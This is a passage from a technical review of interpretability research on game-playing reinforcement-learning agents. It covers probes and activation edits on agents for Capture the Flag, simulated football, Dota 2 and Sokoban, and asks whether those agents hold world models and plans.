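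*Zero-Shot Action Generalization with Limited Observations* (2025) applies the idea to agents that choose actions. The method first learns a representation of each action from a small number of observations, then trains a policy that takes these representations as input. It also adds artificial actions during training, each a weighted average of two real action vectors, to keep the policy from relying on the particular actions in the training set. The policy can then score an action it has never taken, as long as someone has observed what the action does.

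## Reading the situation from an agent's memory: Capture the Flag, football and Dota 2

An action embedding stays the same throughout a game, so any sign that the agent has registered a missing flag or a fallen teammate has to come from its hidden state. Three groups of researchers have successfully trained classifiers to read facts about the game from the hidden states of agents that play in teams. These facts cover the present, the recent past and events up to a minute and a half away. What we can conclude about the agents depends on what else could explain the classifiers' success, and each study rules out different explanations.

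### Two hundred questions about Capture the Flag

In Capture the Flag, two teams each have a base with a flag. Players score by touching the enemy flag, carrying it to their own base and touching their own flag, which must be there. A tagged player drops any flag they are carrying, which then counts as stray, and reappears at base after a delay.

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the shooter Quake III Arena. Each agent sees only its own character's view, as an 84-by-84-pixel image, 15 times a second. Thirty agents trained together in teams of two, over about 450,000 five-minute games on randomly generated maps. Each agent's memory consists of two recurrent networks, one that updates at every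 step and one that updates more slowly, and a store of earlier experiences from the same game.

To find out what an agent had learned, the researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do I have the flag?" They asked each question about five moments, from 20 frames (little more than a second at most) before the present to 20 frames after it, which makes 200 facts. The game engine supplied the true answers for 4.5 million game situations. For each fact, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the numbers in the agent's hidden state into a probability, and tested it on games left out of the fitting. They counted an agent as knowing a fact if the regression predicted it accurately in those games.

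The definition makes knowledge measurable, but it doesn't require the agent to behave in any particular way. A scoreboard would count as knowing the score, because a simple classifier could read it from the lamps.

The measure of accuracy was the *AUC*, the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false ones. It is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random moment when both flags are stray than to a random moment when they aren't. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. Unlike plain accuracy, the AUC isn't higher just because a fact is rare. If both flags were stray 5% of the time, a classifier that always answered "no" would be right 95% of the time, but its AUC would be 50%.

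For "both flags are stray", the AUC was 91% with the main agent and 70% with a simpler agent trained by self-play. Both agents were trained, so the comparison doesn't show how much either network added to what was on the screen. Part of the gap may also come from the agents' different rewards. The simpler agent received Quake's standard points, and got none when a teammate picked up a flag or when an opponent picked up or returned one. The main agents started with a reward or penalty for each of the 13 kinds of event in the game, and an evolutionary process then adjusted the amounts to win more matches. What happened next to the stray flags therefore affected the main agent's reward more directly.

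The facts also became readable in order of their usefulness. Facts about the agent's own base came first, then facts about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later facts about tagging and the teammate's situation. An agent learning from reward would have a reason to learn about flags before teammates, whereas one building a general picture of its surroundings would have no particular reason to do so.

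Jaderberg and colleagues also made a t-SNE map of the hidden states, and found clusters that matched combinations of who had the flags, whether the agent was waiting to reappear, and what kind of room it was in. The room clusters may come from appearance alone, because on indoor maps the program painted the red base red, the blue base blue, corridors yellow and other rooms grey. The flag clusters are harder to explain by appearance, since the simpler agent saw the same kind of image but its hidden states were much less clearly grouped by flag possession.

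### One neuron for a teammate with the flag

After 45,000 training games, a probe could tell from the whole hidden state whether the agent's teammate was holding the flag. At around 200,000 games, a single neuron's activation indicated this. The researchers looked for neurons whose activation, compared with a fixed threshold, gave the right answer at more than 97% of the steps in 100 games. The main agent had four such neurons and the simpler agent had two. The 97% requirement is less strict than it sounds, because if the teammate holds the flag 10% of the time, always answering "no" is already right 90% of the time.

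A dedicated neuron is still striking, because nobody trained the network to isolate this fact. But working out that the teammate has the flag may not require much memory or inference. Players can see their flag status on the screen. If that display shows the enemy flag is gone, and the agent isn't carrying it, then in a team of two the teammate must have it.

Jaderberg and colleagues examined a similar neuron, for "an opponent is holding a flag", by measuring which pixels affected its activation. At first, it was sensitive to the pixels showing the opponent with the flag. Four steps later, after the agent's team had tagged the carrier and returned the flag, it was sensitive to the pixels of the on-screen information. The neuron therefore responds to different visual signs of the same fact. However, both signs were visible on screen, so a probe on the input might have found some of the same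 information.

### Playing on maps the agent had never seen

The agents also played well on random maps they had not seen, so they had not merely memorised where things are. Forty people with experience of first-person games, who had not seen the maps either, played in a tournament with the agents. On average, a team of two agents captured 16 more flags per game than a team of two people. This was partly because the agents had better aim, hitting with 80% of their tags compared with 48% for the people. When the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to the human level, the agents won less often but still more often than people.

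The agents also coped with a change to the game. In "fetch", which is Capture the Flag without opponents, pairs of the main agent collected 37 flags per match without further training. Scripted bots, which have access to the map's layout, collected 14, and the simpler trained agent collected 9. Agents trained only on fetch collected 44.

The bases, walls and flags were in new places in these tests, so an agent that relied on fixed routes would have failed. Once the agent had found the entrances to both bases on a new indoor map, it most often retrieved the memories it had formed there, which suggests how it managed without fixed routes. But the new maps came from the same generator, with the same rules and colours, so the tests don't show how the agents would cope with a map built on other principles.

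The agents handled unfamiliar maps better than they handled opponents who had studied their habits. After six hours of practice on one complicated map, two professional game testers could consistently beat a pair of agents by charting the routes the agents preferred and avoiding them. When every game had a new map, the testers won only 25% of the time.

### Football: what the network adds to its input

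A probe on the raw pixels would have been a weak control in Capture the Flag, because a weighted sum of pixels is poor at recognising anything. Probing the input is a better control in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021), because the agents receive positions and velocities as numbers, which gives a simple classifier a fair chance of finding facts in the input.

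The agents play two against two. Each one controls a simulated human body with 56 joint movements, and chooses new target positions for the joints every 30 milliseconds. Training began with imitation of recorded human movement and continued through drills, such as dribbling and shooting, to full matches. The researchers took 500,000 moments from 512 matches and fitted two logistic regressions to predict each fact about the game, one from the agent's hidden state and one from its raw observations. They gave the second regression five consecutive observations, which provided 0.15 seconds of memory and let it estimate velocities.

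Each score below is a balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy when the fact is true and the accuracy when it is false, so guessing gives 0.50.

| Fact | Probe on observation | Probe on hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is on the ground | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Teammate is on the ground | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Opponent is on the ground | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Agent is closest to the ball | 0.65 | 0.88 |
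| Teammate is closest to the ball | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Ball is within 2 m of the opponents' goal | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Agent is shooting | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Agent is dribbling | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The network kept the information that its own body was on the ground, gave less weight to other players' falls, and gave more weight to who was near the ball. Only three of the 39 facts with published scores were harder to read from the hidden state than from the observation.

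The hidden state looks more like a selection of what was useful to the agent than a faithful copy of the scene. A network that only passed its input along would not make the ball's position clearer while losing track of which opponents had fallen. The information about falls isn't just stored in a more complicated form, since a classifier with hidden layers of its own did hardly better on opponents' falls (0.69). Liu and colleagues suggest that other players' falls matter less to the agent's behaviour. But a fallen opponent cannot easily block a shot, so a full model of what will happen next would need to include falls.

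Part of the jump from 0.65 to 0.88 comes from geometry that a small neural network could learn from the same input. Finding who is closest to the ball requires comparing distances, which involve squares of coordinates, and a weighted sum can't compute those. The researchers tried a more powerful classifier on the hidden state, where it added nothing for this fact, but did not report one on the observation. The result still meets the condition that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg set for a *learned* world model, because no equally simple probe could read the fact from the input.

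The training reward also directly encouraged the network to compute whether the player was the closest on its team to the ball, because only the closest player earned a small reward for moving towards it. "Agent is shooting" has another problem. It describes the agent's own kick, which the hidden state helps to choose, so the probe may be reading the agent's next movement rather than a fact about the match.

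Another weakness is that Liu and colleagues split the moments at random between fitting and testing, whereas the Capture the Flag study kept whole games apart. Moments 30 milliseconds apart are nearly identical, so a test moment could be almost the same as one used for fitting. This probably matters little for common facts, but it could inflate the scores for rare events such as long passes.

### Moving the teammate

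In the football study, Liu and colleagues also tested what affects the agent's play. They moved a single object to a random place on the pitch and measured how much the probabilities of the agent's actions changed. After about five hours of training, moving the ball had 40 times the effect of moving the teammate and 700 times the effect of moving an opponent. By the end of training, those ratios had fallen to under 5 and about 10, so the trained policy does respond to where the other players are.

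The researchers also staged a scene in which the agent had the ball deep in its own half, two defenders stood in the middle and the teammate waited on one wing. The agent kicked towards the teammate's side less than half the time early in training and 60% of the time after full training. The part of the value function that predicts goals also gave somewhat higher estimates when the ball travelled towards the teammate's wing, with a correlation between 0.2 and 0.4.

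Liu and colleagues say these results suggest that "agents understand the benefit of kicking toward a teammate". The evidence is modest, since 60% is not far above the 50% expected from kicking to a random side. But the value test suits the claim better than a map of clusters, because it varies where the ball is going and measures whether the agent's estimate of the future changes in the right direction. Neither test examines how the hidden state represents a particular fact, such as "my teammate is closest to the ball", so the agent could respond to the teammate's position through some other part of its computation.

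The study also found that the better an agent played, the more accurately a probe could predict future facts from its hidden state. This held among five agents from one population and across populations trained in different ways. Good players may anticipate more, but they also produce more orderly matches, and the next few seconds are hard to predict from any source when players keep falling over. A probe on the raw observations from the same matches would have helped separate these explanations.

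### Dota 2: events a minute away

Raiman and colleagues trained decoders on OpenAI Five's hidden state to predict much further ahead. Some predicted events, such as the team destroying a tower, the enemy destroying one of the team's buildings, or a hero reaching a certain part of the map. Others predicted rewards, such as those for kills, and the chance of winning.

The difficulty was to obtain correct answers for training. OpenAI Five learned from slices of play 34 seconds long, or 256 steps, and the software didn't wait for a match to finish before using them. If a tower fell a minute after the start of a slice, nothing in the slice showed it. The solution was to give each moment a label that shrinks with the time left before the event:

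$$y_t = \max(\gamma\, y_{t+1},\; x_t)$$

Here x_t is 1 if the event happens on the next frame and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1 − 1/900. The label is 1 just before the event and is multiplied by γ for each step further back. There are 256 steps in 34 seconds, so 30 seconds before the event is about 226 steps back, where the label is 0.78. The label is 0.61 at 60 seconds and 0.47 at 90 seconds.

At the end of a slice, the next label is unknown, so the decoder's own prediction replaces it. Suppose a tower will fall in 60 seconds and the slice ends after 34, leaving 26 to go. A good decoder then outputs about 0.80, which is γ to the power of 196. Discounting this back over the slice's 256 steps multiplies it by 0.75, which gives 0.61 at the start of the slice, the same label as if the whole minute had been visible.

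At first the decoder's predictions at the edge of a slice are useless, so it learns only from events inside the slice. Once it predicts those well, its predictions become useful labels for the preceding slice, and it learns to predict events from earlier and earlier in the game. Value functions learn about distant rewards in the same way.

The output of such a decoder combines how likely an event is with how soon it would happen. A decoder trained on these labels does best by outputting the average label over all possible futures. An output of 0.47 could therefore mean that a tower will certainly fall in 90 seconds, that it has a 60% chance of falling in 30 seconds, or that it has a 47% chance of falling immediately. Only the first case involves a prediction 90 seconds ahead.

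The researchers used 4,000 separate games to choose a cut-off for turning the decoders' outputs into yes-or-no predictions, then tested the decoders on 1,000 games of self-play. They reported *recall*, the share of events that the decoder predicted, and the *F1 score*, which also falls when the decoder predicts events that don't happen. For the team's own objectives, performance peaked at about version 10,000 of the agent. For enemy objectives, it was still improving at version 56,000, the end of training.

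For each objective, Raiman and colleagues also recorded when the first correct prediction appeared. Hidden states from later versions allowed earlier predictions. They conclude that there is "empirical evidence of planning future objectives 30-90 seconds ahead of time", though the paper's abstract mentions subgoals minutes ahead. However, the earliest correct prediction is a generous measure, because a decoder that predicted every tower's fall from the first second of the match would score perfectly. The 30-90 second figure therefore depends on how many false predictions the cut-off allowed.

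Two controls are also missing. The decoders have several layers, so they may compute part of the prediction themselves rather than read it from the agent's memory. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same doubt about the first, nonlinear probes of Othello-GPT. Raiman and colleagues also report no decoder trained on the raw observation, which includes the positions of all visible heroes and the health of units and buildings. If five heroes are marching towards a nearly destroyed tower, a decoder would hardly need the agent's memory to predict the outcome.

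### A plan or a forecast?

Even with these controls, a successful prediction would not show whether the agent's memory contains a plan or a forecast. A *plan* is a stored choice of an outcome, and this choice causes the agent to take the actions that lead to that outcome. A *forecast* is an estimate of what will happen, whether or not the agent has chosen it. Both carry information about the future, so a decoder can succeed with either.

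An agent may also have neither. For example, an agent with no memory might follow a single rule, to walk to the nearest enemy tower and attack it. A decoder could predict the attack a minute in advance from the agent's position, even though the agent has stored no decision about the next minute and only applies the same rule at every step.

Raiman and colleagues expected to find plans in the recurrent memory because they considered it one of the few mechanisms that could keep the agent's actions consistent over long stretches. But the agent could also act consistently because its situation changes slowly. Heroes halfway to a tower are still about halfway there at the next step, and if attacking was the best choice a moment ago, it usually still is. There is also reason to doubt that the memory holds long plans, because OpenAI Five's training traced the effects of stored information on later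 choices through only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds. A 90-second plan could still develop, since the hidden state passes from step to step and the value function reflects distant rewards, but training never directly rewarded the agent for storing one.

Some of the study's decoders predicted events that the agent can't have planned. They could predict which of the team's buildings the enemy would destroy, and the team had surely not chosen to lose them. In self-play the enemy is a copy of the agent, so whatever leads the agent to attack could also help predict an enemy attack, but the information still concerns another team's actions. One decoder predicted that a hero was about to die, and the hero then narrowly escaped. Since the technique also finds information about enemy attacks and unwanted deaths, its success in predicting the team's own attacks isn't enough to show that the agent had planned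 them.

The matches against the world champions, OG, contain more suggestive cases. In the first game, a decoder predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to complete it. In the second game, the decoder predicted an attack deep in enemy territory until an enemy hero came to defend. A player who had planned the attack might well have abandoned it then, but an observer with no influence on the game would also have stopped predicting it.

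The same ambiguity arises in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), which studies simpler agents that search for food. Linear decoders could read an agent's position 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future from the recurrent states of these model-free agents. The paper takes this as a sign of memory and planning. Memory is a natural explanation for the past positions, but the future positions could have a simpler explanation than planning. An agent that keeps moving in one direction has a predictable position even if it has never chosen a destination.

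Researchers who study language models have begun using more careful wording and stricter controls. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) calls information about later words "planning-compatible", which leaves open whether the model uses it to plan. The paper compares its probes with a baseline that uses only word frequencies. In ordinary text, the probes no longer clearly outperformed this baseline at eight words ahead. A similar baseline for Dota 2 would use only the minute of the match and which towers were still standing.

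*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses a decoder that outputs every step of a plan at once, to try to prevent the decoder from doing the planning itself. A decoder that produced one step at a time could use its early predictions to narrow down the later ones, and so construct a sensible route that the model had never represented. The Dota 2 decoders avoid this particular problem because they predict events rather than sequences of actions.

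A better test for OpenAI Five would use moments when the visible situation leaves the choice open, such as when two towers are equally exposed. Suppose one decoder could predict from the hidden state which tower the team would attack, but another could not predict it from everything the agent had observed. This would suggest that the agent had already made a choice. To show that this choice causes the attack, researchers would have to change it in the hidden state and see whether the heroes go to the other tower.

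### Facts that are present but unused

The three studies answer different doubts, and one important doubt remains open in all of them:

| Doubt | Study that addresses it |
|---|---|
| The agent has memorised places | Capture the Flag, through play on new maps |
| The fact was equally easy to read from the input | Football, through probes on the observation |
| The agent ignores other players | Football, by moving them |
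| The hidden state concerns only the present moment | Dota 2, through predictions of later events |
| The agent doesn't use the decoded fact | None of the three |

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) shows that the last doubt is a practical one. Its tasks are small enough that perfect play can be calculated. An agent watches a string of symbols, choosing about half of them, and the rest are random. Each symbol moves a machine from one state to another, and the agent earns a reward if the machine finishes in one of certain states. The agent never sees the machine's state but could work it out from the symbols.

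In one task, the string had to end in 1000. A probe on the trained agent's activations identified the machine's state 62 percentage points more accurately than always guessing the most common state. Yet the agent earned only 41% of the reward for perfect play.

In another task, the string had to end in 101. Allchin edited the activations so that the probe would read a different state, then checked whether the agent switched to the symbol that this state called for. Five separately trained agents switched in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% after random edits of the same size. In two of them, the targeted edit worked no better than a random one. Agents with the same design and training can therefore differ in how much a fact that a probe can read affects their actions.

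The same experiments also give some support for inferring what an agent knows from how well it plays. The agent earned at least 85% of the best possible reward on only two of the 106 randomly generated machines where the probe failed to recover the state adequately. In these tasks, then, agents rarely played well without representing the state. But the machines had at most seven states and tracking them was the main difficulty, whereas an agent can win a Dota 2 match in many ways without keeping track of any particular fact.

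The Capture the Flag agent would have been a good subject for an edit of this kind. Jaderberg and colleagues had already found that agents midway through training often followed a teammate who carried the flag. Researchers could hold the neuron for "my teammate is holding the flag" at its active value while the teammate has no flag, and count how often the agent follows that teammate. Researchers later made similar edits to an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, where a plan is easier to tell from a forecast because nothing moves unless the agent moves it.

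## Sokoban: plans that can be read and changed

Two research groups have read the future routes of boxes from the hidden state of a model-free Sokoban agent and changed those routes by editing its activations. This is good evidence that the agent represents the consequences of its actions and uses them to choose its moves, though the evidence comes only from a game whose rules never vary.

### The puzzle and the agent

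Sokoban is played on a grid of walls and open floor. The player moves up, down, left or right, and pushes a box one square by walking into it, if the square beyond the box is free. The aim is to get every box onto a target. The levels in these studies have a playable area of 8 by 8 squares, with four boxes and four targets.

The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and the level is lost unless the corner is a target. A box can also seal a corridor with another box still inside. The usual reward scheme can encourage these mistakes. The agent gains 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and loses 0.1 for every step, so an early push onto the nearest target earns a point at once, even if it makes the level impossible to finish.

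Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the agent, called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), in 2019. Its network has three recurrent layers, and each layer's memory is a grid with the same layout as the board, holding 32 numbers for every square. A layer updates each square's numbers mainly from the numbers for that square and its eight neighbours. The network runs through all three layers three times before every move, and each pass is called a tick.

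Guez and colleagues found that the agent solved more levels when they made it stand still for a few steps at the start. This suggests that the agent plans, though extra computation could help an agent for other reasons.

### Three conditions for planning

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) define planning by three conditions: the agent forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions; it evaluates them by predicting their consequences; and the plans influence what it does. A model-free agent could meet these conditions, whereas the usual definition in reinforcement learning would exclude it by requiring an explicit model of the environment.

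To find plans, the researchers looked for two concepts that apply to a single square: the direction from which the agent will next enter the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. The correct value depends on what the agent later does, so they could label a square only after the episode had ended.

The smaller of their two kinds of linear probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer held for the square in question. It had 160 parameters, one weight per number for each of the five possible answers. The larger probe also used the numbers for the eight surrounding squares and had 1,440 parameters. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. They also trained baseline probes on the agent's raw observation of the same squares.

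Because "never" is the right answer for most squares, Bush and colleagues used the macro F1 score instead of accuracy. It averages the F1 scores for the five answers with equal weight. The table shows the macro F1 score for the best of the three layers in each case, calculated from the published scores for each answer.

| Concept and field of view | Probe on observation | Probe on agent's memory |
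|---|---|---|
| Agent's direction, one square | 0.23 | 0.86 |
| Agent's direction, nine squares | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| Box's direction, one square | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| Box's direction, nine squares | 0.52 | 0.95 |

The one-square baseline is weak, since a single square of the input shows only whether it holds a wall, a box or something else. But the same limit makes the result for the memory impressive. Whether a box will leave a square to the left can depend on walls and boxes across the board, and a weighted sum of 32 numbers can't compute that, so the network must have already computed the answer and stored it at the matching square. Widening the view helped the baseline much more than it helped the probes on the memory, which also suggests that the information is stored at individual squares.

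### How the routes form

When the probes' readings are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually join into paths from particular boxes to particular targets. Bush and colleagues decoded these arrows tick by tick and found that several routes could grow during the same tick. In some levels a route grew forward from a box, and in others it grew backward from a target until the two parts met. Computer scientists call this *bidirectional search*, and it suits Sokoban because the boxes and the targets are both obvious places to start.

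The second condition requires evaluation, and the evidence for it consists of examples. In one level, the arrows first pointed a box down a corridor along the shortest route. There, the box would have blocked the agent from reaching the spot it needed to push the box along the next stretch. Within a few ticks, the arrows switched to a longer route that worked. In other levels, the arrows first pointed two boxes to the same target, then redirected one of them.

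The researchers also changed levels during play. When they added a wall across a planned route, the arrows formed a detour in all five published examples. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows moved to it in three of the five. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent may treat some routes as finished and stop looking for better ones. They designed these levels by hand to make the plans easy to see, so the examples don't show how often the agent revises a plan in ordinary play.

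A more systematic test uses corridors. One box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns a point immediately but blocks the corridor. If the agent builds routes backward from the far end, longer corridors should require more computation before it detects the problem, and they did. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no extra steps of standing still for corridors of 2 squares, one for 6, two for 10 and three for 14. There is no obvious reason why a reflex that recognised blocked corridors by their appearance would take longer in proportion to their length.

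### Editing the plan

To test the third condition, Bush and colleagues edited the agent's memory. Each probe has a vector of weights w for every answer, such as "a box will leave this square to the right". Adding that vector to the memory g at a square makes the probe more likely to read that answer there:

$$g' = g + w$$

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push one box to its target by a short or a long route. Without an edit, the agent took the short route. For the edit, they wrote "never" on the squares of the short route and the appropriate direction on the first square of the long one. The edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar length.

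| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well in most columns, and their success varied greatly from one set to another. This is probably because each level offers only two routes, so anything that puts the agent off the short one may send it down the other. The result for box routes in layer 3 is the most convincing, since random edits there rarely worked. In layer 1 the advantage over random vectors is modest.

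Writing "never" along the short way might also make the agent treat those squares as walls. When Bush and colleagues left out that part and wrote only the first direction of the long way, the edits worked less well. The drop was large for the agent's own path and much smaller for the box's route. Writing in a direction therefore seems to change the box's route, whereas the agent's path depends more on which squares it avoids.

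Another experiment is harder to explain as simple steering. It used 200 levels of the blocked-corridor kind, none of which the agent could solve without extra time. In one version, the edit encoded only that the agent would later step onto the target at the mouth of the corridor, and nothing about the box. At a suitable strength and in the right layer, this edit was enough for the agent to push the box out of the way instead of onto the target, and then solve the level.

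The effect depended on which layer the researchers edited. In layer 2, writing the agent's future step worked very well, but writing the box's new direction worked no better than writing random vectors. In layer 3, the box edit worked much better than the step edit. Bush and colleagues infer that the network checks its plans for conflicts in or just after layer 2. If so, the edited step conflicted with the planned push, and later processing resolved the conflict by changing the push, which is the kind of specific, indirect effect that editing a plan should have.

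### Ordinary hard levels

Hand-built levels with two clear options may make the method look better than it is. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own 1.29-million-parameter DRC network and tested it on difficult levels from a standard collection. Their probe for box directions predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance.

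They also used a more careful edit. If h is the memory and p is the probe's vector for the wanted direction, then

$$h' = h + \max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p)\,\frac{p}{\|p\|^2}$$

This makes the smallest change that raises the probe's reading to a chosen level α, and makes no change if the reading is already high enough. The researchers also set the readings for the other directions to zero.

The box edits changed the move as intended in 49.3% of cases. This figure is lower partly because an arbitrary change of direction often ruins a hard level, for example by pushing a box against a wall it can't leave. The agent tended not to carry out such pushes. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any one worked without an obvious deadlock, the figure rose to 82.5%, though this measure is generous because it allows three attempts. The agent may have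 resisted ruinous pushes because it evaluated them, or because the edit changed only one square and the memory of the surrounding squares still held the old plan.

Edits to the agent's path worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the generous measure, far below the rates above 90% that Bush and colleagues achieved. The difference probably comes from the levels. In the hand-built levels, the agent had to choose a path before it reached any boxes. In other levels, it walks mostly to push boxes, so the planned box routes determine its path.

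These experiments also show that the agent can revise its plan. When the researchers imposed a poor route and then stopped editing, the agent usually worked out a better one and followed it.

### Walking in circles to gain time

The trained agent sometimes walks in a loop and returns to where it started without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues propose that this gives the network time to improve its plan, even though the agent loses 0.1 points for every step.

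Several measurements support this. Most loops begin in the first five steps of a level, when a hasty push is most dangerous. The agent's plans are worse when a loop begins, with an F1 score of 51%, compared with 68% at similar moments without a loop. They then improve by 0.96 points per step during loops and by 0.60 points per step outside them. Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops. Replacing each loop with the same number of steps standing still left the agent's course unchanged for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of the levels.

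They also trained versions of the agent that could wait, with a smaller penalty than for moving. The smaller the penalty for waiting, the more the agent waited, but the total number of looping and waiting steps stayed roughly constant.

Taufeeque and colleagues call most of the loops deliberate, and the experiments show that training favours loops because they give the agent time. But a probe for whether the agent was currently in a loop reached an F1 score of only 31%, against 12.8% for a probe that always predicted a loop, and the researchers conclude that the network doesn't represent being in a loop. So the agent may have learned to stall when its plan is poor without representing that it is stalling.

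### Larger puzzles

The recurrent part of the network applies the same weights at every square, so it can run on a board of any size, but the final layers require a fixed number of squares. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced those layers with probes that read the next move from the memory. On a public collection of puzzles made by people, the modified agent solved 221 of the 486 levels that fit within the original board size and 64 of the 484 that were larger in both dimensions. Some of the solved levels had three to four times the area and number of boxes of any training level.

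The transfer has limits. In a series of simple zigzag mazes, the agent solved every maze up to 15 by 15 squares and failed at 16 by 16 and above, however much computing time it had. A person who understood the smaller mazes would have no trouble with the larger ones. But the agent may fail because its network can't sustain a long route, rather than because of how it builds one, and the group's later work supports this explanation.

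### From probes to circuits

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied how the network's weights build a route. They found that much of the plan can be read without probes, because many of the 32 numbers, or channels, that each layer keeps for a square already stand for a direction of movement. A high value in a "box right" channel at a square means that a box there will go right. Across the three layers, 59 of the 96 channels represent paths this way.

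To test whether these path channels matter, the researchers erased the values stored in them from the previous step, but let the network recompute them from the current observation. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they erased the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they erased 37 path channels chosen at random, so the number of channels alone doesn't explain the difference.

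Routes grow through the weights connecting the channels. If the "box right" channel is active at one square, the weights activate it at the next square to the right, where the push would take the box. Another set of weights extends routes backward from targets. Connections between channels for different directions are weaker, so a route turns mainly when it can't continue straight. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values that stop the route. These values can also travel back along it, erasing a dead end so that an alternative can develop. When two routes compete for the same box, their channels suppress each other until one route remains.

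Some channels hold plans for later. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second move until the first is over. The matching short-term channel becomes active only after that.

Editing the box channels directly produced the intended change of action in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than using the probes had. Multiplying the weights that extend routes by 1.4 enabled the agent to solve a level of 40 by 40 squares, which suggests that the signal for a long route had been dying out before the route was complete. The researchers examined one network in detail and found the main mechanisms in four others trained separately.

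Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model covers states but leaves out the effects of actions. The weights in the Sokoban network also encode effects of actions, such as how a push changes a box's position and where a push is impossible. Taufeeque and colleagues rightly describe this as part of a transition model. The weights describe movement along the routes that the network is building, and nobody has shown that the network could predict the whole board after an arbitrary series of moves.

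### Search or a learned heuristic?

Alternatively, the agent may have learned a *heuristic*, a rule of thumb for producing promising routes, and never work out what its moves would lead to. In the simplest version, the rule would connect the look of the board directly to the next move, and the arrows would be a by-product with no effect on the moves. The edits rule out this version, because changing the arrows changes the moves, including moves that the edit did not specify.

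A more serious version is that the agent follows the arrows but does not compare plans by their value. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They looked for a representation of each plan's value and did not find one. A probe on the whole memory explained at least 97.7% of the variance in the network's overall value estimate. But an average over all the squares was nearly as good, so the probe was probably just counting how many squares the agent was going to step on. Probes at individual squares showed no pattern that matched the values of different plans. The thinking time a level required also did not correspond to the work done by A*, a standard search algorithm. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search in this sense.

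The circuit study partly revises this. The path channels do contain competing partial routes, obstacles weaken some of them, and the strongest route prevails. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activations to a value function for individual moves, and even present the network as an example of a *mesa-optimizer*, a learned system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. Yet the activations don't measure the length of a route. If one route needs 4 new squares and another needs 8, and each grows by one square from both ends at every pass, the first is complete after two passes and the second after four. The first route therefore becomes dominant before the second is complete, and the network picks the shorter route without comparing their lengths. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

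The agent therefore chooses between routes by a heuristic that can be exploited. The agent also fails in odd places, such as a level where it keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target. But an agent can choose between routes by a heuristic and still know where each one leads. The arrows show where the boxes will go, the weights extend them according to what a push does, and the agent changes them when a wall makes a push impossible. An agent that represented only which moves usually lead to reward would not need any of this. By the three conditions of Bush and colleagues, the agent plans, though the evidence for evaluation is somewhat weaker than for the other two.

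### One game with fixed rules

Such knowledge can develop unusually easily in Sokoban. The agent sees the entire board, every push has the same result every time, and there is no opponent. The network's design also helps. Its memory has the shape of the board and passes information between neighbouring squares, so the network did not need to learn this spatial structure. The recurrent design isn't essential, though. A probe could also predict box directions from a network without memory, built from similar local connections, with an F1 score of 84.5%, but that network can't improve its plan from one step to the next. Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs of planning in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

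These experiments changed the layout of the board but not what an action does. Some boards had extra or missing walls, some had more boxes, some were larger, and some didn't even include the agent. If boxes began to slide until they hit something, the weights that move a planned box one square per push would be wrong, and they would stay wrong because they are fixed after training. The agent's memory might record where a box had ended up, but the agent would probably keep planning by the old rule.

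## Chess: look-ahead that is present and sometimes overruled

Editing the Sokoban agent's planned routes often changed its moves, so its plans affect what it does. The link is less simple in chess, where a network can work out a winning continuation and still rate a different move higher. Earlier research on whether AlphaZero's chess network represents anything a chess player would recognise led to this finding.

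### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which tries out sequences of moves suggested by the network's policy and evaluates the resulting positions with the network's value function. Training shifts the policy towards the moves that the search visited most. The whole program is model-based because the search applies the rules of chess, but the network has no built-in component for predicting what a move does.

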